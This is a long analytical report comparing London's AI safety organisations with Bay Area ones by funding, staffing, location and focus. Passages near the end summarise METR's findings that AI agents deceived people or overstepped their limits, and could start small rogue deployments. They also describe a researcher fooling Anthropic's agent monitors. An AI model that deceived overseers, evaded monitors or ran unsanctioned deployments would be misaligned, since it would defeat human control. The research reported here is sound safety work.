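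Tom Reed stayed closer to the British field. At AISI he worked mostly on testing models before release. He then joined GovAI and is now a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. People have moved in several directions, but the best-known recruits to AISI came from developers and other parts of the field rather than from Apollo, Conjecture or ControlAI.

### Does AISI crowd out the independents?

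AISI is a strong competitor. It has more than twice as many technical staff as Apollo has staff in total. It can often test models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It was also the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, as tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. A donor, or a good researcher deciding where to work, might reasonably ask why London needs a small charity or start-up to do similar work with less access.

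The work of AISI and Apollo overlaps only in part. AISI covers many dangers, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons, while Apollo has spent three years mostly on scheming. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI could also give it a kind of access that testing finished models doesn't, but the pilot's terms are disputed, so it is too early to say that the independents have caught up.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's own access has also come under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. A government might hesitate to publish a finding that would upset a company whose investment it wants in Britain. Resolution wrote that "it is easier to be loud from the outside" when explaining why it hadn't joined an AI developer. The same is true of government, since civil servants generally can't campaign against their ministers' policy.

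The evidence on staffing is mixed. AISI attracts talented people despite paying less than private companies, so it may well attract some who would otherwise have joined a London nonprofit. tomsmilton argues that it also brings people from American developers to Britain for a few years, after which they can help British start-ups. This works only in part. Irving, for example, joined AISI from DeepMind in London and then took his experience to Berkeley.

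The civil service also has trouble keeping and using specialists. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate staff, and slow security clearance that can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain long from contributing to classified discussions. An independent organisation can promote a talented newcomer in a month. For some foreign researchers, that could make a London start-up a better employer than AISI, even if AISI has more interesting models.

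AISI also helps its supposed competitors. Safety nonprofits around the world use its evaluation software, which saves them from building their own, and its grants pay for work it doesn't want to do itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed going further by making AISI an independent technical body that would, among other tasks, support third-party safety assessments. The paper opposed turning AISI into a regulator, because developers and other experts might then trust it less. AISI and independent firms would compete less if AISI set the methods and checked the testers while the firms did more of the testing. But AISI would still need to test some models itself, or it would soon lose the skill to judge other testers' work.

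### A small network with shared funders

Critics can point to many connections among the people and organisations involved. Hogarth's venture capital firm lists Conjecture among his investments. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its first advisory board included Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, and its partners included the center's evaluation team, ARC Evals. Coefficient Giving has funded Longview, CLTR and Apollo. CLTR has advised the government on AI risks, and AISI has funded it to count those risks.

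The diagram doesn't show that anyone misused these connections. Conjecture was not among the Taskforce's nine partners, so Hogarth's investment doesn't seem to have won it that role. Shared charitable funders don't explain the choice of Faculty and Advai, which are commercial firms with other clients. The Taskforce's advisory board also included people from the national security community and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in AI. In 2023 few people had tested a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, so a government that excluded everyone with ties to the others would have had hardly anyone to consult.

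There is better evidence that the network influenced which problems the government chose to study. AISI concentrates on severe risks from advanced AI and leaves out bias and freedom of speech, roughly as the large safety funders would. People most worried about unfair automated decisions could fairly complain that the government set up an institute for the better-funded side. But the security services have their own reasons to support AISI's priorities. The Commons committee noted that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

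The network has had much less success in securing binding rules. Three years after the Taskforce began, Britain had no law giving AISI access to models, and ministers had refused to support Alex Sobel's bill. Ministers also met AI companies far more often than they met ControlAI. This suggests that a small group of safety organisations had not captured British policy, since its members would presumably have obtained more than a research institute that needs the companies' permission to access their models.

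A recent complaint about conflicts of interest concerned an AI developer rather than a safety charity. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the job a global lobbying role. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she said that holding both positions was a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, and whether some conflicts are too serious to be handled by stepping out of particular decisions.

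Her questions would be just as useful for AISI's grants and contracts. AISI could publish which reviewers had worked for an applicant or shared a funder with it, and which had recused themselves. Outsiders could then check whether connected applicants did better than others of similar quality, which a diagram of friendships and donations can't show.

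## Why founders chose London

Few founders of London's AI safety organisations have publicly explained why they set up there. Judging by their careers, many chose London because they already lived in the city or had come to Britain for work. The government's interest in AI came too late to explain why the first technical groups chose London, but it gave them a strong reason to stay.

### What founders have said

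Conjecture announced on 8 April 2022 that it was in London, but didn't explain why. The founders answered questions online over the next two days in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). One reader asked how the company differed from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Connor Leahy's answer was mostly about research, but ended with the location: "Not everyone lives out in the Bay". In another reply, he hoped that Conjecture, then in a temporary office in Southwark, would become a hub for AI safety in Europe. He didn't claim that London already had a community worth joining.

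Apollo's founders gave no reason for choosing London either when they launched in May 2023. *Announcing Apollo Research* mentions the city only in its opening line. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, grew up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety, according to Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?*, an interview from shortly before the November 2023 summit. That doesn't explain why he started Apollo in London in particular.

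The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which runs the shared office where Apollo worked, gave much fuller reasons. In its launch post of early 2024, LISA listed these advantages:

- **Developers.** London was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices.
- **People.** Many researchers and programmers wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners, family or culture.
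- **Government.** Britain had held the first AI safety summit, set up AISI and made immigration easier for researchers. Officials and researchers were within 30 minutes of each other.
- **Travel.** Visitors from America, Europe and the rest of Britain could get there easily.

This list is partly a sales pitch to donors and members. LISA used nearly the same words in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects. Some of the list also describes events that happened after founders had chosen London. LISA opened in September 2023, two months before the summit and the creation of AISI. OpenAI announced its London office in June 2023, after Conjecture and Apollo had launched.

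ControlAI's location is easier to understand, since its founder came from Conjecture and one of its first campaigns was about the British summit.

### Home, visas and pay

The founders of the older organisations mostly started them in the city where they already worked. Natalie Cargill was a barrister in London before Longview, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had worked in government, and Holistic AI began at University College London.

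The founders of Conjecture and Apollo had more choice. According to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, Gabriel Alfour had run a cryptocurrency consultancy in France and met Leahy through the online group EleutherAI. People who had worked together online could have based their company almost anywhere. Hobbhahn told the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he had studied in Tübingen, Germany, from 2015 to 2023, finishing with a doctorate in machine learning. He started Apollo at about the end of that period, with no long career in Britain to keep him there.

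Visa rules probably made London more attractive to many foreigners, though none of these founders seems to have named them as a personal reason. The main American visa for skilled workers has an annual cap and a lottery, from which some nonprofit research organisations are exempt. Britain has no such cap, but since 2021 most EU citizens moving there for work have needed a visa too. Leahy said in April 2022 that some of Conjecture's staff were unable to move to London.

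Foreign founders are also common in British business generally. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Three Big Ideas #58* reports that 54% of Britain's 100 fastest-growing companies have at least one founder born abroad. Apollo is led by a German and one of Conjecture's founders is French, but this is weak evidence that British visas suit AI safety in particular.

There is less evidence that founders came to save money. Conjecture advertised pay competitive with "FAANG" (large American technology companies such as Facebook and Google). It may have meant their London salaries, which were usually lower than those in California, so the location could still have saved it money. Apollo paid below competitive rates in 2023, but its founders intended to raise salaries as it grew. By 2025 it was offering evaluation researchers at least £100,000.

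London's large AI companies also make staff more expensive. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI have all hired people who worked at LISA. A nearby start-up can recruit from these employers but can also lose staff to them, since they can usually pay more.

### DeepMind, the universities and Westminster

Hogarth (2024), in *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, traces DeepMind's origins to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg meeting at University College London's Gatsby unit, where neuroscientists and machine learning researchers worked together.

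London's best-known safety groups did not come out of DeepMind. Most of Conjecture's first team came from EleutherAI, Hobbhahn from Tübingen, and several of the policy groups' founders from government or law. DeepMind's researchers have been more important as teachers than as founders. James Fox, LISA's research director, wrote an Oxford doctorate on AI safety with DeepMind's Tom Everitt as one of his supervisors. Neel Nanda, another DeepMind researcher, recalled in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he had mentored two trainees who worked from LISA's office.

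The speakers at a workshop in March 2026 give some idea of whom a safety researcher can meet in London. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, brought more than 200 people to the city for two days of talks. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes talks by 34 speakers, including eight from Google DeepMind, four from AISI, and one each from Apollo and Faculty. An independent researcher in London could have met a dozen people from the city's two largest safety employers, though some of the other speakers had flown in from America for the event.

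Being near government matters most to groups that want to change policy. ControlAI's advisers need to meet MPs, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience places experts in departments. A technical group can do most of its experiments anywhere with an internet connection, but in London it may get invitations that a foreign group would not, such as Apollo's invitation to show its work at the 2023 summit. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, ran workshops with the government and worked with a civil servant who regularly used LISA's office.

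These advantages were much smaller when Conjecture launched in 2022. The government had no Frontier AI Taskforce then, and few ministers had reason to consult a start-up about superintelligence. When Apollo launched in May 2023, the Taskforce had barely begun work. Apollo's founders may have expected the government's interest to grow, but they didn't give this as their reason for choosing London.

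### Distance from Bay Area opinion

Some founders may have chosen London to get away from the Bay Area's views on AI safety. Many safety researchers in the Bay Area work for AI developers, hope to work for them, or share offices with people who do. Living 5,000 miles away could make it easier to criticise those companies or pursue an idea that Bay Area researchers consider hopeless.

When asked in April 2022 why Conjecture's founders had not joined an existing group, Leahy replied that doing so would have meant compromising on their research. He also thought other researchers undervalued the founders' chosen directions. This explains why he started a separate organisation, but not why he started it in London. Conjecture's harshest criticism of Bay Area researchers came in 2023, during its dispute with anonymous critics, so it is weak evidence of what the founders had wanted a year earlier.

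LISA wanted researchers with different ideas to work near each other, and promised to guard against groupthink by supporting many kinds of research. It did not present this as an advantage of London over Berkeley. Its admissions process could also produce groupthink, since leaders of organisations already in the office help choose newcomers.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that AI companies' safety teams considered too narrow a range of strategies, partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink". He thought independent organisations could try other strategies. But his own new organisation, Resolution, is based mainly in Berkeley, so he evidently believed that researchers could escape the companies' way of thinking without leaving the Bay Area.

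### The shared office

LISA, London's best-known home for independent safety research, grew out of MATS, a Berkeley training programme that had been sending some of its trainees to London. Mike Brozowski had managed MATS's business operations in London, and Joe Murray had also worked for its London programme. Brozowski co-founded LISA with MATS's two co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who served on LISA's board without pay. Fox joined Brozowski in leading the organisation.

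LISA's office opened in September 2023. That autumn Apollo worked in a shared space in Whitechapel, which was probably LISA's first office. By early 2025 LISA had moved to the Old Street area, and its registered address is in Holywell Row, Shoreditch. Apollo's 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, listed its own office in the same building.

A small organisation can waste a lot of time finding a lease, buying chairs and sponsoring its first foreign employee. LISA took on some of this work by providing desks, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner, and help with immigration and accommodation. Short-term visitors could come free, and long-term residents paid according to what they could afford. LISA also planned to act as a fiscal sponsor for new projects.

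Tenants valued the other people in the office as well as its facilities. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Hobbhahn wrote that conversations over lunch and dinner had led to several research collaborations. Jessica Rumbelow said that Leap Labs had met its first full-time research employee in the office. These testimonials come from satisfied tenants and appeared in LISA's fundraising material, so they don't show how many collaborations would have happened anyway, though a specific hire is better evidence than general praise.

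LISA's early funding proposal set out three possible budgets for a year:

| Budget | What it would pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff and minimal running costs | $1.22 million |
| Core | The above, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million |
| Core and fellowships | All of the above, plus about ten research fellows | $3.74 million |

The basic budget was for an office with capacity for 120 researchers, which works out at about $10,000 each, in line with LISA's own figure. The core budget works out at $19,000 each if the office was full. An office with that capacity may have fewer than 120 desks, because some people come in only part of the week. LISA was planning to move to a larger office when it made this estimate.

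Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records the largest grant, £1,268,000, in March 2025. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* records another of £640,000 over two years. Two more grants were for £563,600 and $237,000. The four total about $3.4 million, less than LISA had wanted for a single year with fellowships. Unless other donors gave a great deal, LISA probably had to drop some of its plans.

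Open Philanthropy also paid for at least one round of ARENA, a course held in LISA's office, and gave start-up money to Apollo, LISA's best-known tenant. If it had stopped funding London groups, LISA, ARENA and Apollo could all have run short of money at once.

LISA had to explain to donors why London needed it when the government had just created AISI. It answered that AISI evaluated frontier models, while LISA housed more fundamental research. That distinction was fair in early 2024 but became less clear as AISI built an alignment team and began funding outside research. Still, a government institute can't offer office space to every new group with an unusual idea.

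By February 2025 LISA had five full-time staff and was looking for its first chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. In its advertisement, LISA named Apollo and BlueDot as resident organisations and listed six training programmes that used the office. It also hosted individuals from more than 50 other organisations and universities, but did not say how many people came on a normal day.

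LISA has since continued as a charity with six trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* shows that one of them, Connor Campbell, joined on 19 March 2026. Kidd and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, are also trustees, so LISA still has close ties to Berkeley. LISA's events calendar lists research talks and hackathons, some with BlueDot.

### Where the staff come from

A new research group needs people who can run experiments on language models, and few universities teach exactly that. Several short programmes train them in London:

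- **MATS** pairs trainees with experienced researchers. Some continue their projects in London after the main programme in Berkeley.
- **ARENA** is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in programming and machine learning.
- **BlueDot Impact** runs courses that introduce people to AI safety, many of whom already have jobs in companies, universities or government.

The second round of the ARENA training programme shared an office with MATS trainees and several safety organisations. People from ARENA's early rounds took jobs at Apollo, Leap Labs, Conjecture and OpenAI. Three of those four employers were in London, so ARENA supplied staff to local organisations as well as large developers.

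Nearly 400 people applied for ARENA's third round, in January and February 2024. Many people wanted the training, but this figure doesn't measure how many got in or found work afterwards. Graduates who found work might have done so without the course, since a programme choosing from hundreds of applicants will pick people employers would like anyway. By the time of Fox's announcement, ARENA had reached its sixth round and was publishing reports on its results.

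There are fewer published figures for MATS's London phase. Henry Sleight, who worked on one round there, reported that one trainee had accepted a job at an organisation in LISA's office and that several others had started projects with people they met there. Even one good researcher can matter a lot to a team of eight.

BlueDot has many more graduates, but they are harder to connect to London. It had more than 2,000 when it wrote its testimonial for LISA, probably in late 2023 or early 2024, and they worked at AI companies, universities and governments in various places. An evening course may persuade someone to change career, but few employers would hire a researcher because of it alone.

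Other programmes at LISA have included LASR Labs, Pivotal and PIBBSS, which train researchers, and Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helped Wiser Human get started. Conjecture once offered fellows travel to London, housing and about $3,000 a month, according to the EA Forum. This made it easier for people abroad to try living in London before committing to it.

Policy groups have their own source of recruits in GovAI's three-month fellowships. GovAI had 74 fellows split between London and Washington in 2025, the first year it held the fellowships in both cities.

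LISA's launch post suggests that London had more people trained in AI safety than jobs for them. It reported that many strong graduates of MATS and relevant doctoral programmes were struggling to find safety work because existing organisations had few openings. Someone starting a group in London could therefore hire people who already knew the field, some of whom probably worked in the same office.

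### The pull of America

At least four of the eleven London organisations now have a presence in the United States: Apollo, Longview, ControlAI and Holistic AI, which has made California its headquarters.

Apollo Research has mostly expanded to San Francisco rather than moved there. When it was starting its San Francisco office, it had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe, according to its *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*. Most of the developers that might hire Apollo are near San Francisco, so an office there suits its business. In May 2026 Apollo offered to sponsor visas for the new office and to transfer staff internally. With offices in both countries, it can hire a foreign researcher in London and perhaps move them to California later, so the American office may make the London one more useful.

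The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced a San Francisco office in its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical researchers. According to TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office*, the government wanted to recruit from the Bay Area's technology workers and be near leading AI companies. Opening a second office so soon suggests that London did not supply everything AISI needed.

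Access to investors is a weaker reason to leave London than the American share of venture capital suggests. American companies received 83% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but a few enormous investments in AI developers can account for much of such a total. Conjecture raised its money in 2022 without leaving London. Leahy said then that Silicon Valley investors had attached fewer conditions than charitable funders and could provide the eight-figure sum he wanted. Californian investors were thus willing to fund a London company, at least when investors everywhere were excited about language models.

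American policy may affect safety companies differently from other start-ups. Carl Fritjofsson, of the venture capital firm Creandum, told Fortune that President Trump's looser approach to AI regulation had attracted more European companies to the United States than immigration rules had put off. Looser rules help companies that sell AI products but may reduce demand for audits, although companies that sell audits still have to go where their customers are.

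Some California organisations have also extended their work to London. LISA grew out of MATS's London cohorts, and FAR.AI brought its alignment workshop to the city. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a research job at Resolution that can be based in Berkeley, London or elsewhere. None of the three has moved its headquarters to London. They seem to want access to the city's researchers and visitors while keeping most of their operations in California.

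### Whose reasons are missing

The evidence comes from a handful of founders, most of whom said little about their reasons. Conjecture's best-known explanation is a joke at the end of an answer about something else. LISA gave its explanation in an appeal for members and money. Founders who explain their choice years later may also remember the reasons that turned out well, such as being near AISI, and forget more ordinary ones, such as already living in London.

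A larger problem is that the evidence leaves out people who chose Berkeley. Suppose 100 researchers in Britain each want to start a safety group. Seventy move to Berkeley for its investors and colleagues, and 30 stay for their families. Anyone who interviewed only the 30 would wrongly conclude that founders care a great deal about family and hardly at all about investors.

Irving is one of the few people who left London and whose reasons are public. He left AISI for the Bay Area because of his family, and LISA gave the same sort of reason for people's reluctance to leave London. Though it is only one case, it suggests that personal ties can outweigh professional ones both for people who leave London and for those who stay.

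The training programmes MATS and ARENA could find out more by asking alumni who later started or joined new organisations which cities they had considered, what visas they could get and who had offered them money. They could also ask graduates who wanted to start an organisation but gave up, since a founder who couldn't get a visa for the UK or the US would never appear on a list of organisations in London or Berkeley.

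## How London's organisations compare with those in the Bay Area

London's eleven independent organisations are all small but otherwise have little in common. The table shows each one as of late 2026, or at its last known headcount. A dash means a detail is unclear.

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main income | Staff | Main product | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 2014 | Company owned by Accenture | Clients' fees | More than 400 | AI consulting and testing | London |
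| Longview | 2018 | American charity with a British company | Grants | 35 | Advice to donors | London, Washington, San Francisco |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 2019 | Company limited by guarantee | Grants | 11 (2024) | Policy research | London |
| Advai | 2020 | Company | Clients' fees | — | Tests of AI systems | London |
| Holistic AI | 2020 | Company | Clients' fees | 11–50 (2024) | Auditing software | California, London (2024) |
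| Conjecture | 2022 | Company | Investors | 20 (2024) | Software built from language models | London |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Nonprofit companies in Britain and America | Donations | 9–15 | Campaigns and draft laws | London, Washington |
| Apollo | 2023 | Public benefit corporation | Investors, fees and grants | About 37 | Evaluations and monitoring software | London, San Francisco |
| Leap Labs | 2023 | Company | Investors | 8 | Software for scientific discovery | London |
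| London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | 2025 | Charity | Grants | 5 (2025) | Shared offices | London |
| Wiser Human | 2025 | Undecided at launch | — | 2 at launch | Research on controlling AI | London |

These groups differ most clearly in how they are funded. Those funded by grants and donations still do roughly what they set out to do, while several that need customers or investors have changed course. Leap Labs now sells a tool for scientists, Conjecture put off its research to build software, and Faculty has a new owner. Apollo is a partial exception because it gave up interpretability while it was still a nonprofit.

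### Apollo and METR

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is Apollo's closest counterpart. At first Apollo tested for deception, while METR measured how much work AI agents could do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. METR now also studies whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them, so the two overlap much more than they did in 2023.

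They still rely on different evidence. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

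METR based this on benchmarks, open-ended challenges such as hacking its own infrastructure, and incidents the companies had reported to it privately. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment, the kind of test Apollo became known for. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Apollo would probably reply that by the time such cases occur in ordinary use, it may be too late to learn from them.

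The sharpest difference is in whether they take money from AI developers. Apollo generally charges the companies it tests a fair market price. METR has never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, according to its founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. It also turns down donations from their employees. But it accepts large amounts of free model use, which would be expensive to buy, so it is not wholly independent of the developers.

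The availability of donors probably helps explain this difference. Legal form can't explain it, since Apollo was already charging developers when it was a nonprofit. METR got its first large sum through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run from the conference organiser TED, and has since found many other backers, including foundations and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Apollo was still looking for recurring gifts of $1 million or more at the end of 2024. An evaluator can refuse developers' money only if someone else will pay its researchers, and Barnes pointed out that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. Refusing that money may also make METR more attractive to some donors.

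METR, the Berkeley evaluator, has received support from TED and Jane Street, which have their headquarters in New York, from the British government through AISI, and from the pooled funds of Longview, an adviser founded in London. Being near Silicon Valley therefore doesn't seem to be the reason METR found donors. Apollo, meanwhile, got its first large grants from Open Philanthropy in San Francisco. AISI has also paid Apollo, which reported in its first-year review that AISI had contracted it to develop tests for deception.

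Their work with governments isn't limited to their home regions either. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and Apollo planned a Washington office to advise American officials.

Both have worked with most of the leading developers. METR's most unusual access was at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need to reason in writing to do difficult tasks.

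METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, says METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo's assignment, as announced, extends beyond a single run, because it also covers how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally.

Critics' complaints about OpenAI's programme apply on both sides of the Atlantic. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk to employees, but if one who is not on an approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that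 assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce, an American nonprofit, got only six weeks.

Distance does matter for embedded evaluation. Evaluators have to work at the developer's offices, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes, which is much easier for people who already live nearby. A London group could test a finished model over the internet. If developers move towards embedded evaluation, Apollo will need its San Francisco office more than it did when the office opened.

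### ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, wants to stop superintelligence as much as ControlAI does. Founded in 2000, it spent about 22 years on technical research into how to build such AI safely, then turned to warning people that nobody was ready to do so. Its best-known warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI (2025) reports that interviews with the two reached millions of people.

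The two groups share a plan, but MIRI's governance researchers began with a treaty and ControlAI with a national bill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue safely, while people keep the safe applications they already have. ControlAI's bill starts with a ban in one country and then obliges ministers to seek a worldwide one. Politicians can vote on such a bill now, even if it doesn't restrict foreign developers. A treaty deals better with competition between countries, but no single parliament can pass it.

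MIRI has been moving towards ControlAI's approach. In its early governance work, it asked whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, and what an international halt would look like. It now wants to write detailed packages that a sympathetic politician could use straight away, such as the steps needed to require chips that can prove how their owners are using them.

ControlAI and MIRI also address many of the same people. ControlAI began with British MPs and peers, and has since briefed lawmakers in the United States, Canada and Germany. MIRI concentrates on the American federal government, but has also taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice. In late 2025, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify. One of MIRI's researchers was asked to speak to the UN secretary-general's scientific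 advisers.

MIRI relies more on persuading the public and answering officials' questions, while ControlAI asks politicians one by one for their signatures. This may be partly because MIRI is an American charity with limits on its lobbying, while ControlAI chose legal forms that let it lobby freely.

Founding date explains the rest better than location does. When MIRI began, hardly any politician would have listened to a warning about superintelligence, so research was the obvious choice. ControlAI started in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a concern for ministers. MIRI, in Berkeley, also turned to politics at about the time Conjecture's founders, in London, began calling for a ban on superintelligence. Being close to lawmakers seems helpful but not necessary, since the lawmakers MIRI mainly addresses are across the country from it.

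Money limits both groups. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026. At the end of 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million, and reported raising $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A cryptocurrency investor has since become one of its largest donors, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. ControlAI thinks $50 million a year would significantly raise the chance of an international ban, according to *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*, an AI-written summary of its plans. That is about six times MIRI's budget, and ControlAI had at most 15 staff early in the year.

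### Longview and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is much larger than Longview, though Longview seems to be growing faster. The figures below come mostly from Coefficient's own account and from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum whose numbers are partly guesses.

| | Coefficient Giving | Longview |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety, 2025 | $351–400 million | About $60 million |
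| Expected in 2026 | More than $1 billion | About $350 million |
| Staff working on AI safety | About 70 | About 13 |
| Main source of the money | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Many major donors |

On these figures, Longview directed about a sixth as much as Coefficient in 2025 and will direct about a third as much in 2026. The second fraction is shaky because the bulletin estimated the 2026 figure by doubling half a year's growth in the total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. If one or two donors made very large gifts in the spring, the true full-year figure could be far lower. Longview's totals may also include money for nuclear weapons policy and other causes.

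Coefficient's growth is better documented. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists funding of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, across technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It now makes bigger grants and approves them faster, because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years. Typically, only one person besides the main investigator has to approve a grant. Coefficient took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety.

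Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, the Berkeley nonprofit led by AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. That is about five times its known grants to Longview, CLTR, Apollo and LISA combined, which total a little over $30 million.

Irving had spent more than two years in London building the team and reputation that Coefficient was backing, and he moved for family reasons. If he had stayed, the grant might well have gone to London, so it doesn't show that Coefficient prefers to fund its neighbours.

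Coefficient is larger than Longview mainly because Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of its money. An adviser that has to win over each donor separately would struggle to match that from any city. Location still matters indirectly, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Britain has produced few technology companies of that size. Longview's chances of finding similar wealth may depend on whether employees of AI developers start giving away their shares. Coefficient is planning for many new donors, but it doesn't know how much they will give or when.

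### The start-ups and Goodfire

Investors have given Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, far more money than any comparable firm in London. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). It announced a $50 million Series A less than a year after it was founded (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

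Goodfire raised $207 million in about 18 months. By comparison, Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, and the red-teaming firm Mindgard has raised about $42 million. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

London's organisations trail the Bay Area's by less in research than in capital, partly because some of Goodfire's research began in London, with Lee Sharkey's work at Conjecture and Apollo. Goodfire could work at a larger scale, and in early 2026 it published a method for recording the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters. Leap Labs, with its team of eight, works with much smaller networks. Advai and Holistic AI mostly test how systems behave, so they have little research comparable to Goodfire's.

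Location explains this difference better than it explains the others. Two of Goodfire's main early backers, Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, are Californian firms, and Anthropic invested in its second funding round. The developers most likely to want to examine the internals of a frontier model are also nearby.

Some of Goodfire's advantage probably also came from timing. It started after researchers had shown that sparse autoencoders worked on large models, and during a much bigger boom in AI investment. Conjecture was looking for money before either had happened, but by August 2026 Mindgard could raise $30 million from London. Legal form explains little of the difference. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, according to Signalbase's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B*, but so is Apollo, and Juniper Ventures has invested in both.

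Goodfire gave up some independence to raise capital. It will place researchers at OpenAI while Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns shares in Goodfire. Apollo's rules forbid it to take investment from any company it tests or expects to test. Goodfire's findings are also meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The arrangement may be a good way to make a model safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI than Apollo's promised reports would.

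### Does London do policy while the Bay Area does alignment?

People often describe a division of labour in which London handles policy and evaluation, and the Bay Area does technical alignment. Sorting the organisations by their main work gives this claim some support:

| Main work in late 2026 | London | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and testing | Advai, Apollo, Faculty, Holistic AI | METR, Transluce |
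| Policy and campaigning | CLTR, ControlAI | MIRI |
| Technical research on alignment, interpretability or control | Conjecture, Wiser Human | FAR.AI, Goodfire, Redwood Research, Resolution |
| Funding, training and offices | LISA, Longview | Coefficient Giving, MATS |
| Other | Leap Labs | None |

Six of the eleven London groups do policy or evaluation, compared with three of the nine in the Bay Area. Two London groups and four Bay Area groups do technical research.

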